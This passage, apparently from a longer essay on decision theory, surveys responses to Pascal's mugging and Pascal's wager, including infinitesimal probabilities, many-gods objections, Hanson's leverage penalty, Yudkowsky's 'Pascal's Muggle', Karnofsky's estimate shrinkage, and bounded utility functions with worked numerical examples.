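Such an agent would care very little about the threat from Yudkowsky's mugger, because the death of 3^^^^3 people is a finite loss. Unless paying and refusing carried exactly the same chance of hell, the agent would decide whether to hand over the five dollars only by which choice made hell less likely.

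Ordinary decisions would change in the same way. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, the main reason to avoid smoking might be that a longer life leaves more time for someone to discover a source of infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Often the agent would also have no idea how its choices affect the one probability it cares about.

Their most relevant example is a future civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. It can use its resources to build a utopia or to search for infinite value. If it is reckless, it will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure makes it more certain that the search is hopeless, but it carries on because it never becomes completely certain. Its beliefs about infinite value are very accurate from the start and keep improving,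 but its behaviour doesn't change.

Beckstead and Thomas see one way to soften these conclusions. Helping humanity survive and flourish may be the best way both to promote finite goods and to give our descendants a chance at infinite ones. If so, a reckless agent might act much as other people do, though for strange reasons. It is less clear that a similar overlap would stop the victim of Pascal's mugging from handing over his wallet.

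### Giving the threat no weight

The threat works at any ordinary positive probability, so the victim might try to give it some other kind of probability, or none at all. The obvious choice is zero, because zero times infinity counts as zero in this theory. The victim can assign zero to hell without thinking it impossible. Hájek and Jackson point out that a radium atom may decay at exactly noon, although the usual theory gives decay at that precise instant a probability of zero.

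Assigning infinite punishment a probability of zero has a serious drawback for a learner, because no evidence can raise that probability. Even if the agent watched a mugger drag a thousand people who refused into a burning pit, it would have to look for another explanation. It would also see nothing wrong with a bet that costs it a fortune if hell exists and pays nothing if it doesn't. Hájek cites Abner Shimony's proof that, more generally, an agent without an open-minded prior can be willing to accept bets that might lose it money and can never gain it any.

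An infinitesimal probability is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If hell is worth −ω, so that N is ω, and Δ is 1/ω, then Δ × N is exactly 1, and the agent should refuse to pay more than 1 unit. An open-minded agent therefore seems able to limit what it pays without ruling anything out. Some philosophers argue for infinitesimal probabilities by imagining infinitely many possible gods. They argue that if the evidence doesn't favour any of these gods, each should get an equal, infinitesimal share of the probability.

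This defence works only if the probability is small enough to offset the punishment. A hell that inflicts 1 unit of harm on the first day, 3 on the second, 5 on the third and so on has running totals of 1, 4, 9, …, so Ord gives it a size of ω². Multiplying that by a probability of 1/ω gives an expected harm of ω, so the agent should again pay any finite amount. The mugger can overcome an infinitesimal probability by describing a worse hell, just as he overcomes a small finite one by naming a larger number. He doesn't need a worse hell if the agent compares the chances of hell first, because such an agent treats an infinitesimal difference in those chances as outweighing any finite loss.

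Evidence also has almost no effect on an infinitesimal probability. If the agent multiplies it by a likelihood ratio of a million, or of a googolplex, the result is still infinitesimal. Only evidence that is infinitely more probable if the threat is true than if it is false could raise it to an ordinary number. Nor can any finite amount of ordinary evidence make an ordinary probability infinitesimal. Chen and Rubio imagine a man, Blaise, who wouldn't sell his ticket to heaven at any price until "tons of evidence" that it is a fake make him willing to name one. They conclude that his probability that the ticket is real has become infinitesimal, but such evidence couldn't have made it so if it started as an ordinary number. A billion unpunished refusals can't make a threat's probability infinitesimal either, because 1/(n + 2)² is an ordinary number for every finite n. And the complexity prior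 gives every hypothesis with a finite program an ordinary positive weight from the start.

Perhaps the victim's evidence is too poor to support a single probability. He might give the threat a range instead, such as from 0 to 1 in 1,000. He should refuse if the probability is zero and pay if it is any higher, so the theory doesn't require him to pay. Hájek has argued that Pascal's wager fails against such a person. Susanna Rinard replied that if God's existence is neither necessary nor impossible, a rational person's range can't include zero.

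The range is also a poor starting point for learning. The agent updates every probability in it, but the lower end stays at 0 whatever happens. Pascal said that reason can decide nothing about God's existence, which might suggest a range from 0 to 1. The upper end of that range can't move either, because a probability of 1 stays at 1. The probabilities in between shift but still fill the whole range, so neither a billion unpunished refusals nor a billion punishments would narrow it.

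The last possibility is not to assign the threat any probability, not even zero, as one might with a coin one knows nothing about. The expected utility of refusing is then undefined. Hájek and Jackson note that nothing can exceed an undefined quantity, so neither paying nor refusing is the better option. The agent also has no prior to update when it gets evidence. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal considers declining to give any probabilities, and the mugger asks what else he would decline to give them for. Someone who gives a probability to rain needs a reason not to give one to the mugger's story.

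### Many gods

A victim who keeps ordinary probabilities can still refuse if complying carries an equal danger. Denis Diderot raised an objection of this kind to Pascal's wager in the eighteenth century. If there are many possible gods with different demands, serving one may anger another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

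A rival god doesn't support the objection if it offers only finite rewards or treats everyone the same. Some defenders of the wager reply that one should still choose a god who offers heaven and hope it is the right one. That advice fails if a perverse master is among the possibilities, or if heaven might come from something other than a god, such as a machine that gives everyone endless pleasure.

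Chen and Rubio work out an example. Zeus rewards his followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists:

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Athena or Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

Athena makes no difference to the choice. Following Zeus is better than atheism by 2ω × (probability of Zeus − probability of Apollo). If Zeus has a probability of 50% and Apollo 10%, the difference is 0.8ω in favour of Zeus. If Zeus has 10% and Apollo 20%, it is 0.2ω in favour of atheism. Finite considerations matter only if the two probabilities are exactly equal.

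Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is "not, after all, an end run around the evidence". Evidence about which god exists can change the decision even when the stakes are infinite, but only the sign of Δ matters, not its size. Even the sign no longer settles the decision if one side can offer a higher order of infinity. In another of their tables, Apollo's reward is infinitely larger than anything Zeus can do, so a 10% chance of Apollo outweighs a 50% chance of Zeus.

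### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan apply the same idea to finite threats. In their dialogue, a stranger interrupts as Pascal reaches for his wallet. The stranger suggests that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he declined. This possibility is no more outlandish than the mugger's story, but the mugger doesn't mention it.

They don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. An unnecessary car journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel. The chances of the mugger knocking Pascal out don't cancel either, since Pascal can lower them by stepping back. Remote possibilities cancel only when each has an equally likely partner of equal value.

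The difficulty is how equal they have to be. In Bostrom's dialogue, where the promise of 10¹⁸ days has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal should keep his wallet only if refusing brings the same reward with at least 99% of that probability. That sounds achievable, but the mugger can raise the offer. Suppose that the probability of punishment is about 10⁻¹⁸ whether the agent pays or refuses, and that paying costs 1 unit:

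| Threatened loss | How closely the two probabilities must match |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | to within 1% |
| 10³⁰ | to one part in a trillion |
| 3^^4 | to about 3.6 trillion digits |
| Hell | exactly |

Hiller and Hasan acknowledge this problem. In their dialogue, the stranger compares the chance that the wallet grows wings and lands in the mugger's sink with the chance that it lands in Pascal's, and the mugger replies that his sink is probably bigger. The stranger accepts that some of these possibilities may objectively be more likely than others, and that Pascal perhaps should take the offer if the totals differ. But he argues that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other.

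### Would better knowledge make the balance exact?

The stranger's defence is strongest when Pascal knows nothing. Two identical sealed jars of sand almost certainly hold different numbers of grains, but for someone with no information to separate them, the expected number is exactly the same for both. If one jar turns out to be a millimetre taller, the expected numbers are no longer equal. For most purposes the difference is too small to matter, but with 3^^4 units at stake, it would determine the choice.

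The mugger's speech is already information of this kind, because he said he would punish refusal and not payment. Learning more about muggers, simulators or gods would supply more of it. The victim might learn that people carry out their threats slightly more often than they do the reverse, which favours paying, or that powerful beings dislike cowards, which favours refusing. Learning can also remove a difference, for example by showing that a story which seemed to favour one side was a hoax. But there is no reason to expect the remaining differences to add up to exactly zero.

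An agent with a complexity prior can't appeal to ignorance, because its prior gives a definite total weight to the programs in which refusers suffer, and likewise to those in which payers suffer. "Punish those who refuse" and "punish those who pay" may need equally long programs, but each total also includes infinitely many longer programs, so a match to trillions of digits would be a remarkable coincidence. The choice of universal computer affects both totals and could determine which is larger.

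Complete knowledge would settle the matter, as it does for finite threats, but a very long record might not. Suppose an agent starts with no preference between refusing and paying, and learns about each separately. For each, it assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to "never punished". If it happens to refuse first and isn't punished, its probability of punishment for refusing falls from 1/4 to 1/9, while its probability of punishment for paying stays at 1/4. An agent that compares the chances of hell before anything else will then keep refusing for as long as it goes unpunished, no matter how much it loses by refusing. If it had happened to pay first and gone unpunished, it would keep paying instead.

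Experience of both options doesn't remove this sensitivity. If the agent refuses a billion times and pays a billion times without any punishment, the two probabilities are exactly equal again, but one more unpunished payment makes paying look safer by about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. That is enough to make the agent pay 1 unit to avoid any finite punishment above 5 × 10²⁶ units, and any amount to avoid hell. If hell begins only after death, nobody's record of refusals or payments is evidence about it, so the agent has to rely on whatever difference between the two probabilities its prior contained.

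## Priors that penalise large claims

If the agent can't make opposing threats cancel, it could change its prior so that none of them carries much weight. The mugger wins because he can raise N while Δ hardly moves. Suppose instead that, once the agent has heard a threat of size N, its Δ is at most k/N, where k is some fixed number. Then

Δ × N ≤ (k/N) × N = k.

The expected loss from refusing can no longer rise above k, so the agent should refuse to pay more than k. With k = 0.01, it won't pay 1 unit to avoid a threatened loss of 10¹² units, and raising the threat to 3^^^^3 units doesn't change that. The agent may still pay a mugger who asks for less than 0.01.

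Large claims are more often lies than small ones, but evidence of lying doesn't build up fast enough to produce this condition, so the prior has to contain it. Updating then preserves it fairly well. By Bayes' rule, evidence E can multiply a hypothesis's probability by at most 1/P(E), where P(E) is the probability the agent gave E beforehand. An expected loss of at most k can therefore rise to at most k/P(E). An agent that gives a prior probability of one half to "muggers never punish anyone" gives any record of unpunished refusals a probability of at least one half. After such a record, its expected loss is at most 2k for every threat size N. Without the penalty, the same agent would give in to a threat of 10²⁰ units after a billion unpunished refusals.

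### Hanson's leverage penalty

In 2007 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that such a prior is justified because very few people can ever be in a position to decide what happens to a vast number of others. This reason doesn't depend on how honest muggers are. Yudkowsky calls the resulting prior a leverage penalty and works out the argument in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013).

He counts someone as solely responsible for an event if no more than ten people's decisions led to it, and supposes that at most ten such events settle any one person's fate. So at most 10 × 10 = 100 people are solely responsible for what happens to a given person. In a world of M people, there are then at most 100M pairs of a responsible person and a person affected. Anyone responsible for the fates of X people appears in X of these pairs, so there can be at most 100M/X such people. A person picked at random therefore has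 at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

An agent that doesn't yet know who it is should therefore assign a probability of at most 100/X to holding such a position. It can still believe that 3^^^3 people exist, as long as it doubts that their lives depend on its five dollars.

### The Muggle who can't be convinced

Yudkowsky then criticises the penalty with a story about a "Muggle", a person without magic in the Harry Potter books. A stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The Muggle puts the chance of affecting so many people at about one in a googolplex, and declines. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky while people in the next street scream. The Muggle now accepts that the stranger has extraordinary powers, but still can't believe that a googolplex lives are at stake, and refuses to pay.

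A few days later, a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute finds some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. They also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent that by destroying themselves, so if the equations are true, today's people have enormous leverage. The Muggle therefore concludes that the equations are false. The Muggle could accept them only by becoming practically certain that no descendants will ever use dark energy this way, whatever anyone does now. The telescope data support neither conclusion.

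This objection is serious because the defence, which was meant to protect the agent from bad evidence, also blocks good evidence. How much it blocks depends on the numbers. Yudkowsky estimates that the reachable universe could support very roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and their decisions may determine whether any of that life comes to exist. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10⁻⁶⁸.

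Evidence can overcome odds of 10⁶⁸ to 1 against more easily than it seems. Because 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸, 226 bits of evidence are enough to bring the odds to about even, and human eyes send the brain something like a million bits a second. If we take things at face value, hardly anyone but an inhabitant of early Earth would have the experiences a person gets from looking around an ordinary room.

| Prior probability of the leverage | Evidence needed for even odds |
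|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶⁸ | about 226 bits |
| One in a googolplex | about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |

A person who sees a million bits a second for a century receives only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, so nobody can live long enough to collect the evidence in the second row. Yudkowsky adds that the evidence would never be good enough, because the chance that the Muggle's neurons had rearranged themselves by accident to fake the experience would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

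Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, makes a similar objection with smaller numbers in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. Climate change will affect billions or trillions of future people, so the penalty seems to imply that humanity has almost no chance of doing anything about it. But overcoming a prior of one in a trillion takes only 40 bits of evidence, and we have far more than that about where and when we live.

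The ease of overcoming these priors is also a weakness, as Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* shows. The mugger, a stranger in a pub who wants a pint, doesn't claim magic powers. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on realistic, extremely small probabilities that an everyday action will change it. Suppose that buying the pint has one chance in 10⁶⁰ of saving 10⁸⁰ future lives. The expected gain is 10²⁰ lives, and the leverage penalty doesn't reduce it because ordinary experience has already overcome that penalty. Yudkowsky thinks that people in our position should expect to find much better opportunities to affect the future, so they don't need to pursue tiny probabilities. That may make the pint a poor use of money, but it doesn't make its expected value small.

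### Paying for the evidence

Yudkowsky also gives a two-part reply on Hanson's behalf. The first part defends the disbelief. If a googolplex people exist, some of them are probably hallucinating a scene like the one in the alley, and they may greatly outnumber the people who really hold such power. Under the penalty, an agent can believe it has a given amount of leverage only if its experiences are at least as rare as that leverage. Human experience can be distinctive enough to support the belief that one is an Earthling, but not the belief that one is the saviour of 3^^^3 people.

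Suppose the agent begins by giving the mugger's story a probability of 1/3^^^3, and that morning would have given the burning sky less than a one in a billion chance. Suppose also that the sky would certainly burn if the story were true. Seeing it burn then raises the story's probability to at least 10⁹/3^^^3. Multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected gain of at least a billion lives, so the agent hands over the five dollars while remaining sure that the mugger is lying. The result would have been the same if he had offered to save 3^^^4 lives.

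In general, if the evidence is L times more probable when the mugger is honest than when he isn't, the expected loss from refusing him is about k × L, which doesn't depend on N. With k = 0.01 and a price of 1 unit, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 100, and writing more arrows to make N larger doesn't help him. This is a great improvement on the original problem, because the decision now depends on what the reasoner learns, as most people expect it to.

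Still, Yudkowsky finds the reasoning "overly clever" and is uneasy about an agent that pays while assigning such an absurdly low probability to doing any good. He says that if the sky opened in front of him, he would decide his prior had been wrong and start listening. His mugger replies that no human being could receive evidence with a likelihood ratio above 10^(10²⁶), so if any evidence Yudkowsky could receive would persuade him, his probability now must be at least 10^(−10²⁶). Multiplied by 3^^^3, that probability is easily enough to make him pay.

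The mugger is right about the mathematics. If an agent gives itself a one in a billion chance of seeing the sky open, and knows that it would then think the claim 1% likely, its probability for the claim must already be at least 10⁻¹¹. Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent, but thinks this is acceptable for a mind with limited computing power, which can't work out everything its assumptions imply and may learn from a shock that it was wrong. That seems a good excuse for failing to foresee a surprise, but it is harder to accept here, since he has already imagined the surprise in detail and said how he would react.

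### Why one penalty isn't enough

An agent with a leverage penalty can still pay the mugger five dollars. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the agent gives the mugger's offer to save 3^^^3 people a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3. The expected gain is then one life, which is worth far more than five dollars. The agent haggles and pays a penny for a promise to save a five-hundredth as many people. Hanson's ceiling of 100/X is weaker still, because it allows an expected gain of up to 100 lives.

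The expected number of lives saved can also become infinite when summed over all hypotheses. If the agent gives a probability of 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives and so on, each hypothesis adds one expected life, and there are infinitely many hypotheses. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity prior. A hypothesis with a program of K bits that gives the agent power over N people then has a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ/N. It adds about 2⁻ᴷ expected lives, and the values of 2⁻ᴷ for all programs add up to at most 1.

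De Blanc's proof does not apply to the combined prior, because that prior has no computable floor. The reduction in a program's weight depends on how many people the program puts in the agent's power, and for some short programs that number is larger than any computable function of their length. No computer can therefore calculate the combined prior exactly, though the same is true of the complexity prior.

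Yudkowsky saw no better candidate than the combined penalty, though he was not confident in it. Some leverage penalty seemed necessary to him for expected utilities to converge. He called the problem "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open".

### Is the agent a random person?

Hanson's argument treats the agent as a random draw from everyone who exists, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. The rival self-indication assumption also makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of people in it. This multiplies the probability of a world of N people by N, which cancels the 1/N chance of being the one person in it with power over all the others.

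A forum post, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, argues that an agent who counts every life equally should bet according to self-indication. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a world has one person or two, and everyone in it may bet on the number. If each person risks $2 to win $1 on there being two people, the group is equally likely to gain or lose $2, so the bet is fair. The group's fair odds are therefore 2 to 1 in favour of two people, even though the coin is fair.

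Large worlds contain more impostors too, which brings the penalty back, at least for a while. The post considers a series of worlds full of copies of the agent, all following the same policy:

- N copies, one of whom meets a real mugger with power over the rest. This favours paying.
- N copies and no real muggers, but impostors at the usual rate. This favours refusing, because a great many copies would lose five dollars.
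- N² copies, N of whom meet real muggers with power over N copies each. This favours paying.
- N² copies and only impostors. This favours refusing.

The series never ends, and the post compares evaluating it to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1. The expected number of people is infinite, so self-indication doesn't give the agent a well-defined probability that the mugger is honest. Self-sampling gives a probability of around 1/N if the agent counts itself among the right group of people. But the post argues that self-sampling is the wrong assumption for an agent that cares about every copy.

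Infinite populations also cause trouble for the counting argument. Gwern points out that if there are infinitely many people, everyone could be able to affect X others. For example, person 1 could decide the fate of persons 2 to 1,001, person 2 that of persons 1,002 to 2,001, and so on. Everyone would then have power over a thousand others, and no two people would decide the same person's fate. This is impossible in a finite population, because the people would run out. Yudkowsky replies that if the problem appears only with infinity, infinity may be at fault. But an open-minded agent can't assume that the universe is finite.

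### What would make the penalty true

A prior is supposed to describe how likely things are, so Yudkowsky asks what kind of reality would match his. His best suggestion starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists as a universe. Universes with simpler programs would get more "magical reality fluid", and each universe's fluid would be divided among everything in it. In a universe with 3^^^3 people, each person would be 1/3^^^3 as real as the whole universe. Yudkowsky chose the silly name to mark a subject that confused him.

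*More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* develops the idea with an example in which the total amount of reality is 1 and the agent thinks its own share is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a mugger claims power over people with 3^^^3 times that share, their share would exceed the total, so his claim can be true only if the agent's share is far smaller than it thought. An agent that gives this possibility a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ can refuse, because if its share is what it thought, the mugger can control at most 10¹⁰⁰ times that share.

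The defence is now partly a claim about value. If people really do share a limited amount of reality, the penalty is a belief about the world, although nobody knows how to test it. Otherwise, the agent is choosing to care less about each person in a larger universe. According to the post, this is hard to justify because it is unclear why the same experience should matter more in one place than in another. A reader replied that nobody can care about every place equally in an infinite universe, so a weighting of this kind may be necessary to have preferences at all. That is a reason to adopt a weighting, but it doesn't make the weighting a fact that the agent could discover.

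### Penalising time and memory

Simulating N people takes at least N computational steps. A prior that divides a program's weight by its running time therefore gives the mugger's story a weight of at most 1/N. Dividing by memory use has much the same effect if the people all exist at once. Yudkowsky considered this in his original *Pascal's Mugging* post and called it "a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?"

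He gave two reasons for doubt. First, a rough simulation of one person's mind needs much less computing than the quantum physics of the world around it, so a prior like this might favour the simulation. Second, storing lights on a painted backdrop would take less memory than storing real galaxies. Suppose the prior divides a program's weight by the memory it uses. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms and the solar system about 10⁵⁷, so painting the rest of the sky could cut memory use by a factor of 10²³. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's weight, and 10²³ is about 2⁷⁶, so the prior would favour the painted sky if its program were less than 76 bits longer than the program for the real one.

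This penalty applies to every large universe, even if the agent can affect none of it, so it conflicts with ordinary astronomy more directly than the leverage penalty does. An agent can't use evidence to decide whether to adopt it, because if the painted sky shows an observer exactly what the real one would, no observation changes the odds between them. The view that large universes are improbable would at least be a genuine belief, with implications for what exists beyond the reach of our telescopes, but an agent would have to assume it.

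### A constant that experience can change

Gwern divides possible priors according to how quickly probability falls as a promise grows. If it falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can just offer more. If it falls faster, Gwern argues, the mugger can divide his offer into pieces. An agent that refuses to pay $20 for one huge promise might pay a penny for each of 2,000 smaller ones. Gwern concludes that the probability of a promise of size N should be k/N, where k is a constant, because the agent then gives the same answer however the mugger divides the offer.

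The argument against making probability fall faster than the claimed payoff grows is weak. Someone may sensibly trust a neighbour with a hundred loans of $10 but not with one of $1,000, since small debts are easier to repay and the lender learns from each one whether the neighbour pays. Gwern replies that after a series of broken promises the mugger can come back with still smaller offers. The agent might lose something that way, but this is a much milder problem than a mugger who can ask for everything at once.

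He also makes the more useful point that the agent needn't know the right k in advance, because it can lower k each time a mugger fails to deliver. Suppose the mugger asks for 1 unit at a time, and k starts at 8 and halves with every broken promise. The agent pays three times, expecting gains of 8, 4 and 2 units, and then stops. Without the penalty, the mugger could double his offer each time the probability halved, and the agent would never stop.

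The agent can therefore learn the constant from experience, but not that probability keeps falling in proportion to N beyond the largest promise it has tested. Gwern tries to derive that from complexity. He observes that 3^^^^3 is short in our notation but might be immensely long in another, and suggests that the average length over all languages is about 3^^^^3. But there is no obvious way to take this average, because there are infinitely many languages and they need weights. Any universal language can also express ours using a translation program of fixed length, so 3^^^^3 has a fairly short description in every language that isn't very complicated. And a description 3^^^^3 bits long would give a prior weight of 2 to the power −3^^^^3, which is far below the 1/N he wants.

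### An axiom against being mugged

The Anti-Mugging Axiom proposed in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* limits probability times utility but does not justify the limit. As worded there, each state of knowledge has its own bound, and these bounds can be arbitrarily high. The agent can therefore still discover evidence of enormous stakes, so it avoids becoming a Muggle.

A bound that depends on the agent's state of knowledge also leaves room for the mugger. Another participant noticed that when the mugger names a number n, the agent enters a new state of knowledge, "the mugger said n", and the bound for that state may grow with n. The participant proposed one bound for all states of knowledge that differ only in the number named, so that the mugger would have to supply more evidence to get past it. A single bound for every possible state of knowledge would be simpler, but its proposer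 rejected it because, with unbounded utility, there would be some amount of value that the agent could never believe attainable, even if it was.

A bound worth twenty happy years lets muggers take nearly everything the agent has, but with a smaller bound the agent may not bother to save for retirement. A stricter version requires probability times utility to shrink towards zero as utility grows. One way to do this is to give a threat to N people a probability of at most 1/N and let utility grow more slowly than N, for example as its square root. The expected loss from a threat to 10¹² people would then be at most 10⁶/10¹², or a millionth of a unit.

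The proposer eventually said "axiom" was the wrong word, and that the condition should follow as a theorem from any good decision theory. That seems right, because the condition describes how a sound agent should behave without saying which beliefs or values would make it behave that way.

### Shrinking rough estimates

*Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, a 2011 post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposes a statistical adjustment as a solution to Pascal's mugging. The adjustment treats any estimate of an action's value as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior for how valuable actions usually are.

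Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates an action's value as x, and the error in that estimate is also normal, with a standard deviation of s. The value the agent should then expect is

x / (1 + s²).

| Estimated value x | Error s | Value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

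A careful estimate of 10 keeps half of its value after the adjustment, while a very rough one keeps about 1%. If the error is always as large as the estimate, bigger claims end up worth less than smaller ones. But if the error stays at 10, the adjusted value keeps growing with the claim. For a claim of x units with error s, the adjusted value stays below k only if s² is at least x/k. With a claim of 10¹² units and k = 1, the error has to be at least a million units. A mugger's unsupported word surely has an error that large, so the adjustment is enough to reject his offer.

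However, the argument depends mostly on the normal prior. This prior gives a probability of about 10⁻³⁵⁰ that an action's value is more than 40 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability falls even faster after that. An agent can learn the mean and standard deviation from its past actions, but not the shape of the tail. As with promises of money, if there is even a small chance that the probability in the tail falls more slowly than 1/N, the mugger can win by raising N.

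When an agent compares ordinary charities, the adjustment is a real belief supported by experience, since most actions have modest effects. Applying the same curve to beings from outside the universe extends it far beyond anything the agent has experienced.

### Dogmatism about large stakes

Some effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, accept that the penalty is an assumption but still defend it. They reduce a scenario's prior probability in proportion to how much the agent could affect in it, and give scenarios with infinite stakes zero probability. Philosophers call this dogmatism, usually as a criticism. It is unrelated to Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which makes hell very probable.

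Dogmatism lets an agent with unbounded values keep maximising expected utility. The agent remains reckless in principle, since it would accept wild gambles if somebody could guarantee the odds, but given its prior, it almost never faces such a gamble. It can still take ordinary long shots. For example, in a close election with N voters, one vote might have a 1/N chance of changing a result that matters to N people, so voting may be worthwhile.

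Critics call this motivated reasoning, in which the agent adopts a belief because it dislikes what would follow from the alternative. Defenders answer that nobody can learn without doing something similar. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely at the start, the next toss still has a 50% chance of tails. To expect heads, we have to favour simple patterns before seeing any data, and experience can't justify that preference without circularity.

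The comparison shows that relying on an unproved prior isn't a fault in itself, but it doesn't show that the two assumptions are equally good. Favouring simple patterns leads to predictions that the next toss can contradict. The penalty for large stakes makes no difference to predictions about coins, weather or ordinary muggers, and when the agent gets strong evidence of large stakes, in the alley or at the physics institute, the penalty makes the agent ignore it. Usefulness also doesn't determine which penalty to choose, because dividing by N, by N² or by running time would each stop the mugger but lead to different beliefs about the universe.

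Some defenders go further and say that they are describing the agent's choices, not a belief. They can draw on the statistician Leonard Savage, for whom calling rain more probable than snow means preferring a prize that is paid if it rains to the same prize paid if it snows. On this view, a probability of 1/N for the mugger's story just means that the agent won't pay him.

Ordinary bets can test whether such a low prior reflects only how likely people think the mugger's claim is. Suppose the sky has opened, and a bystander offers to pay the Muggle a penny if the mugger is lying, but will take the Muggle's house if the mugger is telling the truth. A Muggle who thinks the probability that the mugger is honest is 10⁹/3^^^3 should accept at once. Most people would hesitate, which suggests that the probability they really assign is much higher, and that they have some other reason for refusing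 to let 3^^^3 lives dominate their decisions.

The expected loss is a probability multiplied by a value, so dividing either one by N leads to the same decision about the mugger. But when evidence arrives, an agent that divides the probability has to go on disbelieving what it sees, whereas one that divides the value can believe the mugger completely, decline the bystander's bet, and still refuse to give up everything it has for 3^^^3 lives.

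## Bounded utility

An agent can limit how much an outcome matters, without deciding how likely it is, by using a utility function with a best and a worst possible value. If B is the largest loss that function allows, the expected loss from refusing the mugger is at most Δ × B, however large an N he names.

Suppose that paying costs c = 1 unit of utility and the bound B is 10⁶ units. If refusing raises the chance of punishment by 10⁻⁹, the threat lowers the expected utility of refusing by at most 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 0.001 units, so the agent refuses whether the mugger threatens a trillion people or 3^^^^3. If refusing raises the chance by 10⁻⁵, a large enough threat can lower the expected utility of refusing by as much as 10 units, and the agent pays. The bound therefore ensures that the agent refuses any threat, however large, if refusing raises the chance of punishment by less than c/B, here one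 in a million. Above that threshold, a large enough threat still makes the agent pay.

### How much evidence is enough

Without a bound, a mugger can look at the agent's record and then add as many zeros as he needs. With one, the record only has to bring Δ below c/B. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of punishment after n unpunished refusals is 1/(n + 2), so about B/c refusals are enough. An agent that gave half of its prior to "muggers never punish anyone" has a probability of 1/(n + 2)², and needs only about the square root of that number. With c = 1:

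| Largest loss B | Refusals needed, all rates equally likely | Refusals needed, 50% on "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | a million | a thousand |
| 10¹² | a trillion | a million |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | a billion |

Bounded utility also makes the convergence theorems more useful. Two people's expected utilities for the same option differ by at most the range of the utility function multiplied by the total variation distance between their beliefs. Where Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies, that distance shrinks to zero, so a bounded agent's expected utilities converge on the ones it would calculate if it knew the true process. If B is 10⁶, the theorem that limited a learner's total loss to 1.39 times the largest possible loss implies that the learner loses at most 1.39 million units to harmless muggers over the infinite future.

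A bound on utility helps even an agent that has nothing left to learn. The machine triggered by radioactive decay has a known 10⁻¹¹ chance of punishing a refusal, so the agent's expected loss from refusing is at most 0.00001 units. Learning can still fail in the same ways as before, because an agent that has always paid has no record of refusals to learn from, and a dogmatic prior can keep an agent obedient even when its rewards lie between 0 and 1.

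### The floor, and hell

Only a limit on how bad things can be protects an agent from threats. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, gives an example of a utility function with an upper limit but no lower one. Utility is −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives. An empty world has a utility of −1, one happy life raises it to −0.5, and no number of happy lives can raise it above 0. If miserable lives count as negative, ten of them give a utility of −1,024, and forty give about −10¹². An agent with these values would turn down Bostrom's mugger, who offers happy days, but Yudkowsky's mugger could sway it by threatening a few dozen lives.

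Many curves have a floor. A simple one turns N units of harm into a loss of

B × N / (N + B).

With B at 10⁶, small harms count almost in full and large ones hardly add to each other:

| Harm threatened | Loss to the agent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 |
| 10⁶ | 500,000 |
| 10⁹ | 999,001 |
| 10¹² | 999,999 |
| 3^^^^3 | just under 1,000,000 |
| Hell | 1,000,000 |

Hell goes at the bottom of the table. It is worse than every finite punishment, but its value is an ordinary number, so the difficulties with ∞ disappear. A 10% chance of hell is better than a 90% chance. A one-in-a-billion chance counts for 0.001 units, so the agent need not give up everything it has to lower that chance slightly. A reckless agent must act on such tiny differences, and Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if they always cancelled exactly (*In Defence of Moderation*).

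The last rows show the drawback. Hell is only 1 unit worse than a trillion units of harm, so the agent would give up at most 1 unit, perhaps five dollars, to exchange certain endless torment for a trillion units of harm. A different curve could make hell much worse than any finite harm, but very large finite harms would still be almost equally bad because they would approach a limit of their own.

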